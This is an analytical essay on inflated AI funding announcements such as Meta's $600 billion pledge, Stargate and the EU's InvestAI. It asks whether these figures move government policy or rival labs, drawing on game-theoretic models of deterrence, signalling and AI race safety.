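### Zuckerberg's $600 billion

On September 4, 2025, Trump hosted nearly three dozen technology executives for dinner at the White House. LiveNOW from FOX's broadcast shows them taking turns thanking him, and one praising the administration's "constructive dialogue" over an antitrust case. Trump asked Mark Zuckerberg how much Meta would spend over the next few years. Zuckerberg answered, "I don't know, at least $600 billion" through 2028 in the United States, and Trump replied, "That's a lot." A live microphone later picked up Zuckerberg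 apologising to Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with" (Engadget's *Zuckerberg caught on hot mic telling Trump 'I wasn't sure'*).

Many people took the remark to mean that Zuckerberg had invented a number to please the president. He explained on Threads, Meta's social network, that he had briefed Trump on two forecasts, one through 2028 and the other through the end of the decade, and that he gave the lower number because he didn't know which one Trump was asking about. This is believable, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later described the same sum as part of the company's planning. But the political element remains, because Zuckerberg was still asking which number the president wanted to use, and a company with several honest forecasts can choose the one that suits the occasion.

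TheCFO's *Meta CFO clarifies Mark Zuckerberg’s $600bn AI investment* reports that Li clarified the figure as the "total envelope" of Meta's planned American spending from 2025 through 2028, including data centres, hiring and the running costs of the business. She also warned that Meta did not have "a perfect crystal ball". The figure was therefore a forecast of spending over four years, the first of which was already mostly over, and much of it was not for new AI infrastructure.

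That breadth makes the target much easier to reach. Meta expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, according to Tomás, in *Meta outlines $600 billion US infrastructure plan by 2028*. For 2026 it expects $135 billion to $145 billion (Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The midpoints add up to $209 billion. If capital spending had to supply the whole $600 billion, Meta would need to invest another $391 billion in 2027 and 2028, or about $196 billion a year. Now suppose that its American wages and other running costs come to $50 billion a year, a round number chosen for illustration. Over four years they would supply $200 billion, leaving $191 billion of capital spending for the last two years, or about $96 billion a year. Meta could then cut its investment by almost a third from the 2026 level and still keep its promise. (Both sums generously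 assume that all of its capital spending is in the United States.)

Meta's wording became firmer as the figure spread. Zuckerberg had introduced the $600 billion figure with "I don't know", but in November 2025 Meta announced that it would invest that sum in American "infrastructure and jobs" over the next three years, according to Reuters' *Meta plans $600 billion US spend as AI data centers expand* (2025). Li's count had included all of 2025, so the same sum now seemed to cover a shorter period. Engadget's *Meta says it will invest $600 billion in the US* called the announcement "light on specifics". Meta has since advertised "$600B committed in America" next to praise from local mayors.

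Meta's later contracts suggest that the original forecast was plausible. In an October 2026 filing, Meta disclosed about $825 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for AI computing and related infrastructure (金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026)). Of this, $454.5 billion was for purchases it generally can't cancel and $355.7 billion was for leases that had not yet begun. The total isn't directly comparable to the $600 billion, because it isn't limited to the United States and some of the leases start as late as 2036. Still, suppliers can hold Meta to these contracts.

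What Meta gained is less clear. In an interview in September 2025, soon after the White House dinner, Zuckerberg called the administration "more forward-leaning on wanting to help build out infrastructure" (Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). Goodwill had not kept Meta out of court that April. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had given the head of the Federal Trade Commission the impression that Trump would support Meta in its antitrust case, but the agency rejected his $1 billion settlement offer and went to trial. Meta won the case in November 2025, eleven days after it formally announced the $600 billion pledge. The judge based the decision on evidence about competition in social media, so the timing alone does not show that the pledge helped.

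### Do officials cite the totals?

If large figures changed policy, officials should sometimes cite a company's or a foreign country's total as a reason to act. This test is imperfect, since officials might be influenced by a number without mentioning it, or cite one to support a decision they had already made. But it is a better test than timing, because governments and companies announced so much AI spending in 2025 that almost any policy measure followed some large figure.

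The clearest example of a politician citing a foreign total as a reason to spend came before Stargate. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, presented a plan for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. He argued that if China was going to invest $50 billion and America nothing, China would inevitably get ahead. He did not say whether the $50 billion was state money or how many years it covered. The $32 billion target came from a national commission that had reported in 2021, so Schumer was using the Chinese figure to argue for an existing target. Congress ended the session without approving the money.

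American officials had used loose Chinese totals before. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI the previous year and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University, drew on budget documents and concluded that the Chinese government was spending a few billion dollars a year on AI research. Jamieson's estimate was for all AI spending in China and theirs only for public research, so both can be right, but it would be a mistake to treat hers as the state's research budget.

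France made the most explicit comparison to Stargate. In February 2025, less than three weeks after the White House launch, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France and called it the French equivalent of Stargate. The comparison works after adjusting for population, since the United States has about five times as many people. The money was to come mainly from private and foreign investors, including up to €50 billion for a campus backed by the United Arab Emirates. Talks with these investors must have been well advanced before Trump announced Stargate, so it probably influenced how Macron presented the sum more than how much the investors offered.

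The European Union launched InvestAI on February 11, two days after Macron's announcement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, aimed to "mobilise" €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories, very large computing centres for training AI models. She argued that the race with the United States and China was far from over, and compared the gigafactories to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Her language was competitive, but she did not base her argument on an American funding total. European officials had been planning shared AI computing centres since 2024, and InvestAI's only link to Stargate is that the two were announced close together.

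China's measures are even harder to attribute to American announcements. The state set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) on January 17, 2025, four days before the Stargate launch, so the fund can't have been a response to it. In the same week as Stargate, the state-controlled Bank of China promised AI companies at least 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) of finance over five years. The bank could hardly have designed a five-year programme in a few days, though it could have chosen when to announce it.

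| Measure | Total it might have answered | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Senate plan for $32 billion a year, May 2024 | $50 billion of Chinese investment | Cited as a reason, for a target set earlier |
| China's national AI fund, January 2025 | Stargate, $500 billion | No link; the fund came first |
| Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan, January 2025 | Stargate | Close in time only |
| France's €109 billion, February 2025 | Stargate | Cited, as a yardstick more than a reason |
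| EU's InvestAI, February 2025 | Stargate | Close in time only |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Chinese funding totals | No link; its case for more power rests on China's grid |
| US data centre permitting order, July 2025 | Stargate | Close in time only |
| Promised US chip tariff exemption, August 2025 | Apple's $600 billion and similar pledges | Commitments to build cited as a reason |

The tariff exemption is the strongest case of a pledge leading to a policy, but even there Trump rewarded the promise to build, not its size. The American AI Action Plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, refers to rivalry with China throughout, but its argument for new power plants is that American capacity has stagnated while China has expanded its grid. A government that wants to know what a rival can do is right to look first at power stations, which are easier to count than investment pledges.

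These are only the best-known cases, and they come from public statements. Officials may take a large figure more seriously in private, or use it in negotiations that leave no record. On the public evidence, politicians use funding totals to justify and present AI policies, but have rarely adopted a policy because of them.

### Governments' own totals

Governments also inflate their figures, often by the same methods as companies. The EU's €200 billion InvestAI figure included €150 billion from a separate private initiative, in which companies and investors had set out what they might invest in European AI over five years. The European Commission added €50 billion and announced the total. Its initial contribution was to come from existing EU programmes, so some of the €50 billion was already budgeted, and less than a quarter of the headline figure was new public money.

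Bank of China's trillion yuan consists of loans, bonds, share purchases and other finance, much of which the borrowers must repay. A reader who treated it as a trillion yuan of state grants would greatly overstate the subsidy to Chinese AI. In the US, the White House includes Stargate on its running list of investments won under Trump, although construction at Stargate's Abilene site began under his predecessor.

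Two governments that compare such figures can each overestimate the other's effort. An American official might treat the bank's lending target as Chinese state spending, while a Chinese official might treat Stargate's $500 billion as money already available. Each could then ask for a larger budget to match. This sequence is plausible, but none of the cases above shows all of it.

### When voters dislike the number

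Large figures are less welcome where the data centres will be built. The jobs and prestige in a national announcement are spread across the country, while local people live with the noise, water use and strain on the electricity supply. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). Lordstown, a Stargate site, has banned future data centres.

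The politics changed further in November 2026, when candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres won elections. One was Gina Hinojosa, governor-elect of Texas, who campaigned on pausing all data centre permits. Texas has three of OpenAI's seven original Stargate sites. After the elections, OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for new capacity in 2027 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*, 2026). It also made commitments on energy, water and infrastructure costs, promised to listen to communities, and began calling its data centres "compute campuses" (Combs, *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*, 2026).

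The federal government can still offer some help that does not depend on local voters. The Ohio campus, for example, would stand on federal land, according to Delo.ua's *OpenAI планує орендувати гігантський дата-центр за підтримки Nvidia та SoftBank*. But President Biden had ordered federal agencies to find land for AI data centres a week before Trump announced Stargate, so the Ohio site doesn't show that the $500 billion headline won access to federal land.

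### Race rhetoric and the missile gap

Funding totals could affect policy more gradually, by making AI seem like a contest that a country has to win. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is risky even if nobody is racing yet, because it can make careful debate and cooperation harder and may persuade a rival to start. In a real race, developers have a reason to skimp on safety, and governments may come to see each other's research as a threat. Winning could also be dangerous, since it could leave one company or country with a great deal of power over everyone else.

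Their argument doesn't depend on money, but headline figures are a convenient way to compare countries, because people can set $500 billion against 1 trillion yuan without asking what either sum will buy. A very small number can also alarm politicians, as DeepSeek's reported training cost did in the same month, so the size of the total evidently isn't what matters most.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese sprint towards superintelligence, and that acting on the story could make it come true. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that governments' reason for racing also makes racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a hurried developer is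 more likely to lose control of the system. They concluded that cooperation would serve both sides better, provided each could trust the other to hold back. Inflated totals make that trust harder to establish, since a country that has slowed down may still appear to be spending heavily.

The cases above mostly suggest that the United States and China are rivals that would compete over AI whatever anyone announced. Schumer already had his target, and Trump's Action Plan cited China's power supply. Research on race rhetoric explains how inflated totals could do harm, but it has not measured how much any particular figure added to the existing rivalry.

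The Cold War "missile gap" shows that governments can act on an overestimate. In the late 1950s American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The overestimate was not the only cause, however, because the build-up continued after the photographs had disproved the gap. The missile gap also differs from AI funding in two important ways. The Soviet Union hid its missiles, whereas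 AI companies publicise their plans, and outsiders can check many of them against filings, permits and satellite images. An inflated funding figure can also help a lab find the lenders who make it true, whereas the American overestimate did not give the Soviet Union any missiles.

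## Does a large war chest deter rivals or spur them on?

The United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had and built more of its own in response. A company that overestimates a competitor's funds might likewise spend more to keep up, or it might decide that it can't win and put its money elsewhere. Economists have modelled both reactions since the 1970s, mostly with factories and patents in mind. Their models help explain when each reaction makes sense, but not how often AI labs react at all.

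### Capacity that a company cannot take back

The classic deterrence argument concerns an established firm and a newcomer deciding whether to enter its market. Dixit (1979) pointed out that the established firm's decisions before entry can influence what the newcomer expects to happen afterwards, and that the firm will try to exploit this.

Suppose the established firm earns 10 if it has the market to itself. If the newcomer enters, the firm can share the market and earn 4, or start a price war and earn 1. The newcomer gains 3 from sharing and loses 2 in a price war. The firm can threaten a price war, but the newcomer knows that the firm would earn more by sharing, so it ignores the threat and enters.

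Now suppose the firm first spends 3 on an extra factory, which makes additional output cheap and raises its earnings in a price war from 1 to 5. After paying for the factory, it would earn 2 by fighting and 1 by sharing. The newcomer sees that the firm would now fight, so it stays out. The firm keeps 7, more than the 4 it would have earned by sharing without the factory.

This works only if the firm is stuck with the factory. If it could resell the factory for the full 3, it would respond to entry by selling it and sharing the market for 4, so the newcomer would enter. An announced but unbuilt factory fails to deter entry for the same reason. Lecture slides on Dixit's article, *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, credit Spence (1977) with showing that an irrevocable investment can be a credible commitment. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture likewise defines a strategic investment as one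 with a sunk cost that the firm credibly can't undo.

For an AI lab, the closest equivalent is compute that it must pay for no matter what happens. Most of Anthropic's computing contracts work this way. A lab that has already committed to paying for its chips can serve extra customers cheaply, so it could respond to a newcomer by cutting prices. But while chips are scarce, it could also rent its spare ones to others, like the firm that resells its factory.

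A funding round commits a lab to much less. The lab can keep the cash it receives in the bank, and if the pledge is non-binding, like Nvidia's letter of intent to OpenAI, even the investor can withdraw. Under the theory, rivals therefore have little reason to retreat because of a headline figure alone.

Even real capacity doesn't always favour the established firm. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, Bagwell and Ramey (1996) consider firms that can avoid fixed costs by leaving the market. A newcomer can then commit to so much capacity that the established firm leaves. To prevent this, the established firm typically has to build less at the start.

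### Money to outlast a price war

A large reserve of money can also deter rivals by convincing them that they could not drive its owner out of business. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) point out in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* that investors often threaten to stop funding a company that performs badly. The threat motivates managers to work hard, but it also gives competitors a reason to hurt the company's performance.

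Suppose a company can cut its prices for a year at a cost of $2 billion, and would gain $5 billion in later profits if a rival's investors then gave up. The price cut pays if the chance of their giving up is above 40%. If the investors have made a binding commitment to keep funding the rival, that chance is close to zero and the price cut is not worth making. But managers with guaranteed funding have less reason to perform well, so investors have to weigh protection from price cuts against the need to discipline managers.

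OpenAI's February round contained both committed and conditional money. SoftBank owed its $30 billion on fixed dates, while Amazon's remaining $35 billion depends on a US stock market listing or a secret milestone. A competitor that could delay both events, perhaps by winning over OpenAI's customers, might keep OpenAI from receiving the $35 billion. Secrecy makes the milestone harder for competitors to block, whatever Amazon's reason for it. In this theory, SoftBank's money protects OpenAI more than its share of the headline figure suggests, and Amazon's conditional money protects it less.

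The theory also suggests that bluffing would help a lab very little. In Bolton and Scharfstein's working paper, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, everyone knows staying in business is worthwhile, and the attack works by damaging the company's relationship with its creditors rather than by changing rivals' beliefs. A lab that exaggerates its reserves might avoid an attack for a while, but a price war would still use up the money it actually has.

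A headline figure may deter rivals more effectively by scaring off their investors, as the investor quoted by AIChief suggested, than by discouraging the rivals themselves. A small lab might be willing to compete with OpenAI but find nobody to fund it.

### A rival that has to guess

Rivals often can't tell whether an announced sum will arrive. Suppose that, before any announcement, a rival thinks a lab has a 0.4 probability of being strong, meaning that it has real money behind it. The rival can keep its planned pace or speed up, for example by bringing forward a training run. Speeding up costs the rival 6. The benefit is 10 if the lab is strong, because the rival would otherwise lose many customers, and only 2 if the lab is weak.

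Let μ be the rival's belief that the lab is strong. Speeding up pays if

10μ + 2(1 − μ) > 6

which means that μ must be above 0.5. At 0.4, the rival keeps its planned pace.

All strong labs announce a large round, and so does a share *f* of the weak ones, using letters of intent and conditional pledges. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the rival's belief after an announcement is

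μ = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6*f*)

| Share of weak labs that announce (*f*) | Rival's belief after an announcement | Rival's best response | Labs out of 100 that make the rival speed up | Weak labs among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | Speed up | 40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | Speed up | 70 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | Speed up | 76 | 36 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | Either | 0 to 80 | 0 to 40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | Keep its pace | 0 | 0 |

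If every weak lab announces, the rival learns nothing from an announcement and does not respond. Needless racing peaks when a little under two thirds of weak labs announce. The rival then responds to almost 80 labs in 100, and nearly half of those responses are mistakes. So if all weak labs had been announcing, a rule that stopped half of them would increase needless racing, because the rival would start to believe the remaining announcements.

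Universal inflation calms a rival only if the rival knows about it. A credulous rival treats every announcement as true, so it speeds up even when *f* is 1. It gains 4 in 40 cases out of 100 and loses 4 in the other 60, an average loss of 0.8. A company that keeps making this mistake with its own money has a strong reason to stop. A politician who calls for a bigger national programme doesn't bear the loss personally, so may stay credulous for longer.

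The example treats an announcement as a yes or no, but real announcements also give an amount. If every lab inflated its figure by the same known proportion, rivals could correct for it. OpenAI's 2026 round was 1.9 times the size of Anthropic's by the headline figures and about 1.7 times without the inflated part of each, so inflation barely changed the comparison between these two labs. Inflation would mislead rivals more if a weak lab could announce the same total as a strong one, but weak labs can't easily do that while they need a rich investor to sign the announcement with them.

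### When the lead looks too large to catch

In the example, a rival gains more from speeding up against a strong lab than against a weak one. It gains less if a well-funded lab will win whatever its rivals do. With the gains swapped, speeding up earns the rival 2 against a strong lab and 10 against a weak one. It still costs 6, so the rival now speeds up only if its belief that the lab is strong is *below* 0.5.

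A rival that believes there is a 0.4 probability that the lab is strong would speed up before any announcement. If half the weak labs announce, an announcement raises that probability to 0.57 and the rival holds back. If all the weak labs announce, the probability stays at 0.4 and the rival still speeds up. When only some weak labs announce, an announcement makes a rival speed up if it thinks it can still catch up and hold back if it thinks it can't. When they all announce, an announcement has no effect in either case.

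Weak labs have a stronger motive to bluff when they expect rivals to retreat. Suppose a bluff does a weak lab 1 unit of harm through legal risk and lost trust, and the lab gains 4 units if a rival holds back. If rivals always held back, every weak lab would bluff, and announcements would stop being believable. But no weak lab would bluff if rivals never held back, so announcements would become fully believable again. The outcome settles where two thirds of weak labs bluff and rivals hold back after a quarter of announcements, which makes the average gain from a bluff equal to the harm.

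Economists' models of patent races suggest which rivals will think they can catch up. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm's effort determines its chance of making a breakthrough at any moment, and its costs rise with the square of that effort. If the patent is worth 1, effort costs half its square and neither firm discounts future income, the equations for firms that can see each other's progress give these levels of effort:

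| Firm's own position | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A firm with no breakthrough works about 30% less hard when its rival has one. A firm with one breakthrough works 76% harder when its rival also has one, because either could win with its next breakthrough.

When progress is secret, revealing a breakthrough is risky because it discourages a rival that is behind but spurs on one that is level or soon draws level. In Kocourek's numerical results, firms reveal a breakthrough immediately only if research is hard, since the other firm will then probably stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, they keep quiet. At moderate difficulty, each firm would like the news to come out but prefers the other to go first, and once one has revealed its success, the other never does.

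Investors rate OpenAI and Anthropic as close to level, with valuations in their 2026 rounds that differ by only 13%. If Kocourek's result carries over to money, a large round at one of them should make the other work harder, but it may discourage a start-up that has yet to train a competitive model.

The comparison is loose, because money helps a lab make breakthroughs but is not a breakthrough itself. Kocourek also assumes that a firm can prove what it reveals without giving away its technology. One of his examples is a drug company that publishes audited trial results but keeps the details of the drug secret. A lab could meet that standard by proving it had received the cash, but not by announcing a headline figure with a redacted condition.

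Good news about one firm can also make its competitors more optimistic about their own prospects. When investors put $122 billion into one AI lab, other labs learn that money is available and may try to raise more than they had planned.

### Safety warnings that reveal progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to modelling how an AI lab responds to a competitor's announcement. It starts from Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped the people who had to repair that software, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

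In the model, a lab has found proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. The lab may also have made an advance that a competitor could still match. Publishing the proof shows that the danger is real, but not directly whether the lab has made the advance. The competitor then decides whether to speed up. It has more to gain from catching up if the lab has advanced, but the danger makes rushing riskier. Labs that have made the advance lose more when a competitor chases them, so they withhold their findings more often.

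In Ding's numerical illustration, 70% of the labs that find a danger have also made the advance. A competitor that speeds up gains 10 if the lab has made the advance and nothing if it hasn't. Either way, it loses 3 from speeding up and another 3 from the danger, so speeding up is worthwhile only if it is at least 60% sure that the lab has made the advance. If a regulator published every finding, the competitor would be 70% sure and would always speed up.

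When publication is voluntary and worth 4 to the lab before subtracting its own reporting costs, the competitor speeds up after only 61% of warnings. If it always sped up, many advanced labs would stay silent, so the share of warnings from advanced labs would drop to 44% and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced labs, and the competitor is indifferent between speeding up and not.

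Raising the value of publication from 4 to 7 makes labs publish more often, and the competitor then speeds up after every warning. Yet the share of warnings from advanced labs hardly changes, at 60.9%. Checking only the accuracy of the warnings, or the mix of labs issuing them, would not reveal the change in the competitor's behaviour.

These results assume that the competitor can still catch up. In a footnote, Ding considers a lead too large to contest. News of progress then discourages the competitor, which gives advanced labs a reason to publicise it. He links this case to two other 2026 papers. Kocourek and Kováč examine when revealing progress makes a rival give up its research. Shao and colleagues study milestones that show both that a technology is feasible and that the announcing firm is further ahead. They find that firms disclose these milestones when the deterrent effect is stronger.

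### From warnings to funding rounds

A headline figure also impresses recruits and suppliers, so a lab may announce it knowing that it will provoke competitors. Ding's model suggests that if those benefits grow, labs will announce more often and competitors may react more strongly to each announcement.

Funding news should provoke a competitor more than a warning that reveals the same amount about progress, because the competitor doesn't learn from funding news that rushing is dangerous. Without the extra risk penalty of 3 in Ding's example, the competitor speeds up if it is at least 30% sure that the lab has advanced. With publication still worth 4, it speeds up after every announcement instead of after 61% of them.

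Other parts of the model carry over less well to funding announcements. In the model, labs can publish a warning only if they have proof of the danger, whereas a weak lab can inflate a funding figure. Strong labs in the model also often keep quiet to avoid being chased, but OpenAI and Anthropic both publicised enormous rounds, and their listed investors would have had to report large payments anyway. Competitors therefore have no reason to discount a funding announcement by assuming that the strongest labs keep theirs secret.

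Ding also lets labs report a danger to defenders privately. In his example, adding this option cuts the competitor's response to public warnings from 61% to 8%, because advanced labs can now get most of the benefit without competitors chasing them. A lab could similarly show lenders and job candidates its bank balance and investment contracts in private. If the lab announces a huge total anyway, it must either expect some further benefit from the publicity or think that competitors won't react much.

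There is little direct evidence that labs react to news about each other. OpenAI expanded its programme for giving security specialists access to its models a week after Anthropic's warning in April, but the programme had existed since February, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the warning affected the timing. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a better example. By its own account, OpenAI started a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a lab can respond quickly even to unproven news, but the rumour was about a research result rather than a rival's funding, and assigning researchers and computers to one mathematical problem costs far less than building another data centre.

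### What rivals do with accurate information

According to Ding's summary, Baik and Kim (2025) find that two competing firms would both commit in advance to publishing what they invest in research, whether they compete by choosing prices or quantities. Disclosure between competitors is therefore not always a bluff or a provocation.

Accurate figures may still make competitors spend more. Ishinagi and Oh (2019), in *Disclosure of Investment Information in Multiple Markets*, report that firms competing on quantity invest more aggressively when they have to disclose their investments. This is probably because, as with the extra factory, an investment can lead a competitor to produce less only if the competitor knows about it.

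Uncertainty about whether a rival is investing can weaken a firm's own incentive to invest. *R&D in a duopoly under incomplete information* finds that firms may have more reason to invest in research when they don't know how far a competitor has cut its costs. If they also don't know whether the competitor has invested at all, their incentive is weaker than with the first uncertainty alone. Inflated funding figures could therefore slow competitors down by leaving them unsure who is investing, though this inference rests on a simple model of two firms.

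According to *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, disclosing an innovation discourages a firm's competitors because it shows that the firm has become more efficient, but also encourages them because they can copy part of the idea. A funding total contains nothing to copy, so it can't encourage competitors in this second way.

Rivals that would prefer to slow down together also need information about each other's progress. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If capabilities get too far ahead of safety, both companies face a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is high enough, each can find it worthwhile to hold back without government intervention. This is harder when a company can hide new capabilities until it releases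 them, because it can build a larger lead before its competitor notices and responds.

Funding news could partly make up for that delay, because a lab needs money for a large training run well before it releases the model. If a lab suddenly received a large amount of cash, rather than pledges, that would be an early warning that it may be about to speed up. But an inflated figure would cause a false alarm, and even an accurate one doesn't show whether the lab intends to use the money for faster development or for serving existing customers.

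### Can shared investors see through the figures?

Some investors know much more than the public about several competing labs. Amazon owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and knows OpenAI's secret milestone. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it through Google DeepMind. If these investors shared what they knew, labs would find it very hard to fool one another.

Investors have good reasons not to tell a lab's rivals what they know about it. They usually agree to keep a company's information confidential, and competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. An investor that is also a supplier may even profit from a rival's mistake. In the signalling example, the rival that speeds up against a weak lab spends 6 to gain 2, so an investor with 10% of the rival loses 0.4. If the same investor supplies all the extra compute and keeps 30% of the price as profit,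 it earns 1.8 on the sale. Its net gain is 1.4, which it would lose by correcting the rival's mistake.

Research on shared ownership doesn't settle whether a large war chest deters rivals or spurs them on. *Disclosure of R&D Knowledge with Cross-Ownership in a Mixed Duopoly* (Zhang, Qi and Li, 2025) finds that a partly state-owned firm and its private competitor fully disclose their research knowledge whatever the degree of cross-ownership. The result therefore doesn't show that a larger shared stake makes firms more open, and it concerns knowledge rather than money.

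Public filings are probably a better safeguard against bluffing than shared investors. Malik needed only a few days to check OpenAI's $110 billion against public documents, and a competitor deciding whether to spend billions in response could easily do the same. It would still have to guess whether Amazon's conditional $35 billion will arrive, but an honest mistake is much more likely there than a successful bluff.

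## What do developers do when they believe they are behind?

A lab that thinks it is behind can raise more money or order more chips, but a new data centre takes years to build. It can save time immediately by testing its next model less thoroughly. An inflated funding figure could therefore do harm by making a rival less careful, even if no rival spent more because of it.

### What a narrow lead does to safety

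*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* is enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

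Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.6. For the team behind, losing would be as bad as a disaster, so it would drop every precaution if that let it win. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its own safety level to 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.2, it would have to cut its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. At lower enmity, the team behind is less willing to risk a disaster, and the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

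Armstrong and colleagues worked out the risk when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), when each knows only its own, and when each knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
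| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge can't tell whether dropping a precaution would decide the race, so it has less reason to drop one. Weak teams take risks once they know their own capability, and if teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close. Knowing everyone's capability is still sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own, as when enmity is 0.5 and maximum capability is 1.

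In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs can now test each other's released models, so they are much closer to the last column.

Nobody in this model has false information, but its numbers can illustrate what an exaggeration might do. If the team behind announces a huge funding round and a leader with a true lead of 0.6 concludes that its lead is only 0.3, the leader will cut its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster will rise from 40% to 70%. Exaggeration by the leader could have the opposite effect, because the leader could take more precautions if the team behind gave up. An inflated figure is therefore most dangerous when it makes a race look closer than it is.

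*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, compares the same three levels of information. It finds that when capabilities are revealed, competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut corners to win. Increasing the chance that a small lead brings victory usually makes a race more dangerous or leaves the danger unchanged. In Armstrong and colleagues' model even the smallest lead wins outright, but an AI lab with a slightly weaker product still keeps many of its customers, so the real pressure to cut corners may be lower than the table suggests.

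Beliefs about a rival's budget can affect spending in a similar way. Suppose two labs compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each lab's chance of winning it equals its share of their combined spending. A lab that expects its rival to spend *R* billion dollars does best by spending

10√*R* − *R*

billion dollars. That is $25 billion against a rival that spends $25 billion, but only about $22 billion against one that spends $10 billion, and about $21 billion against one that spends $50 billion. A poor rival that passes itself off as an equal therefore makes the lab spend about $3 billion more, whereas an equal that claims twice its real budget makes the lab spend about $4 billion less.

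Labs can also overspend when their information is accurate. In this example, two equal labs spend $50 billion between them to decide who gets a market that would be worth $100 billion however much they spent. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, fits a more detailed model of such a contest to company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand for AI responds less to price. So heavy spending by a lab doesn't by itself show that a rival's announcement misled it.

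*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of the contest from two other reasons firms go too fast: they are impatient for profits, and they disregard the harm a disaster would do to others. More accurate funding figures could probably help only with the contest.

### Stopping if the rival stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said a deal to pause would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem in *Racing to Ruin* with two firms, each advancing at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

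A firm whose rival has stopped keeps developing only while the gain outweighs the risk. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3% and carried a 2% chance of disaster, it would continue, but at a 4% chance it would stop. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops at that point can count on its rival to stop too.

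If news travels slowly, that logic can fail. A firm that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival notices, so racing on until disaster can become each firm's best response to the other. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that may be reckless and would never stop. The race always ends in disaster if firms think this likely enough, while two sensible firms will almost certainly stop if they think it very unlikely. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster news can make things worse because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

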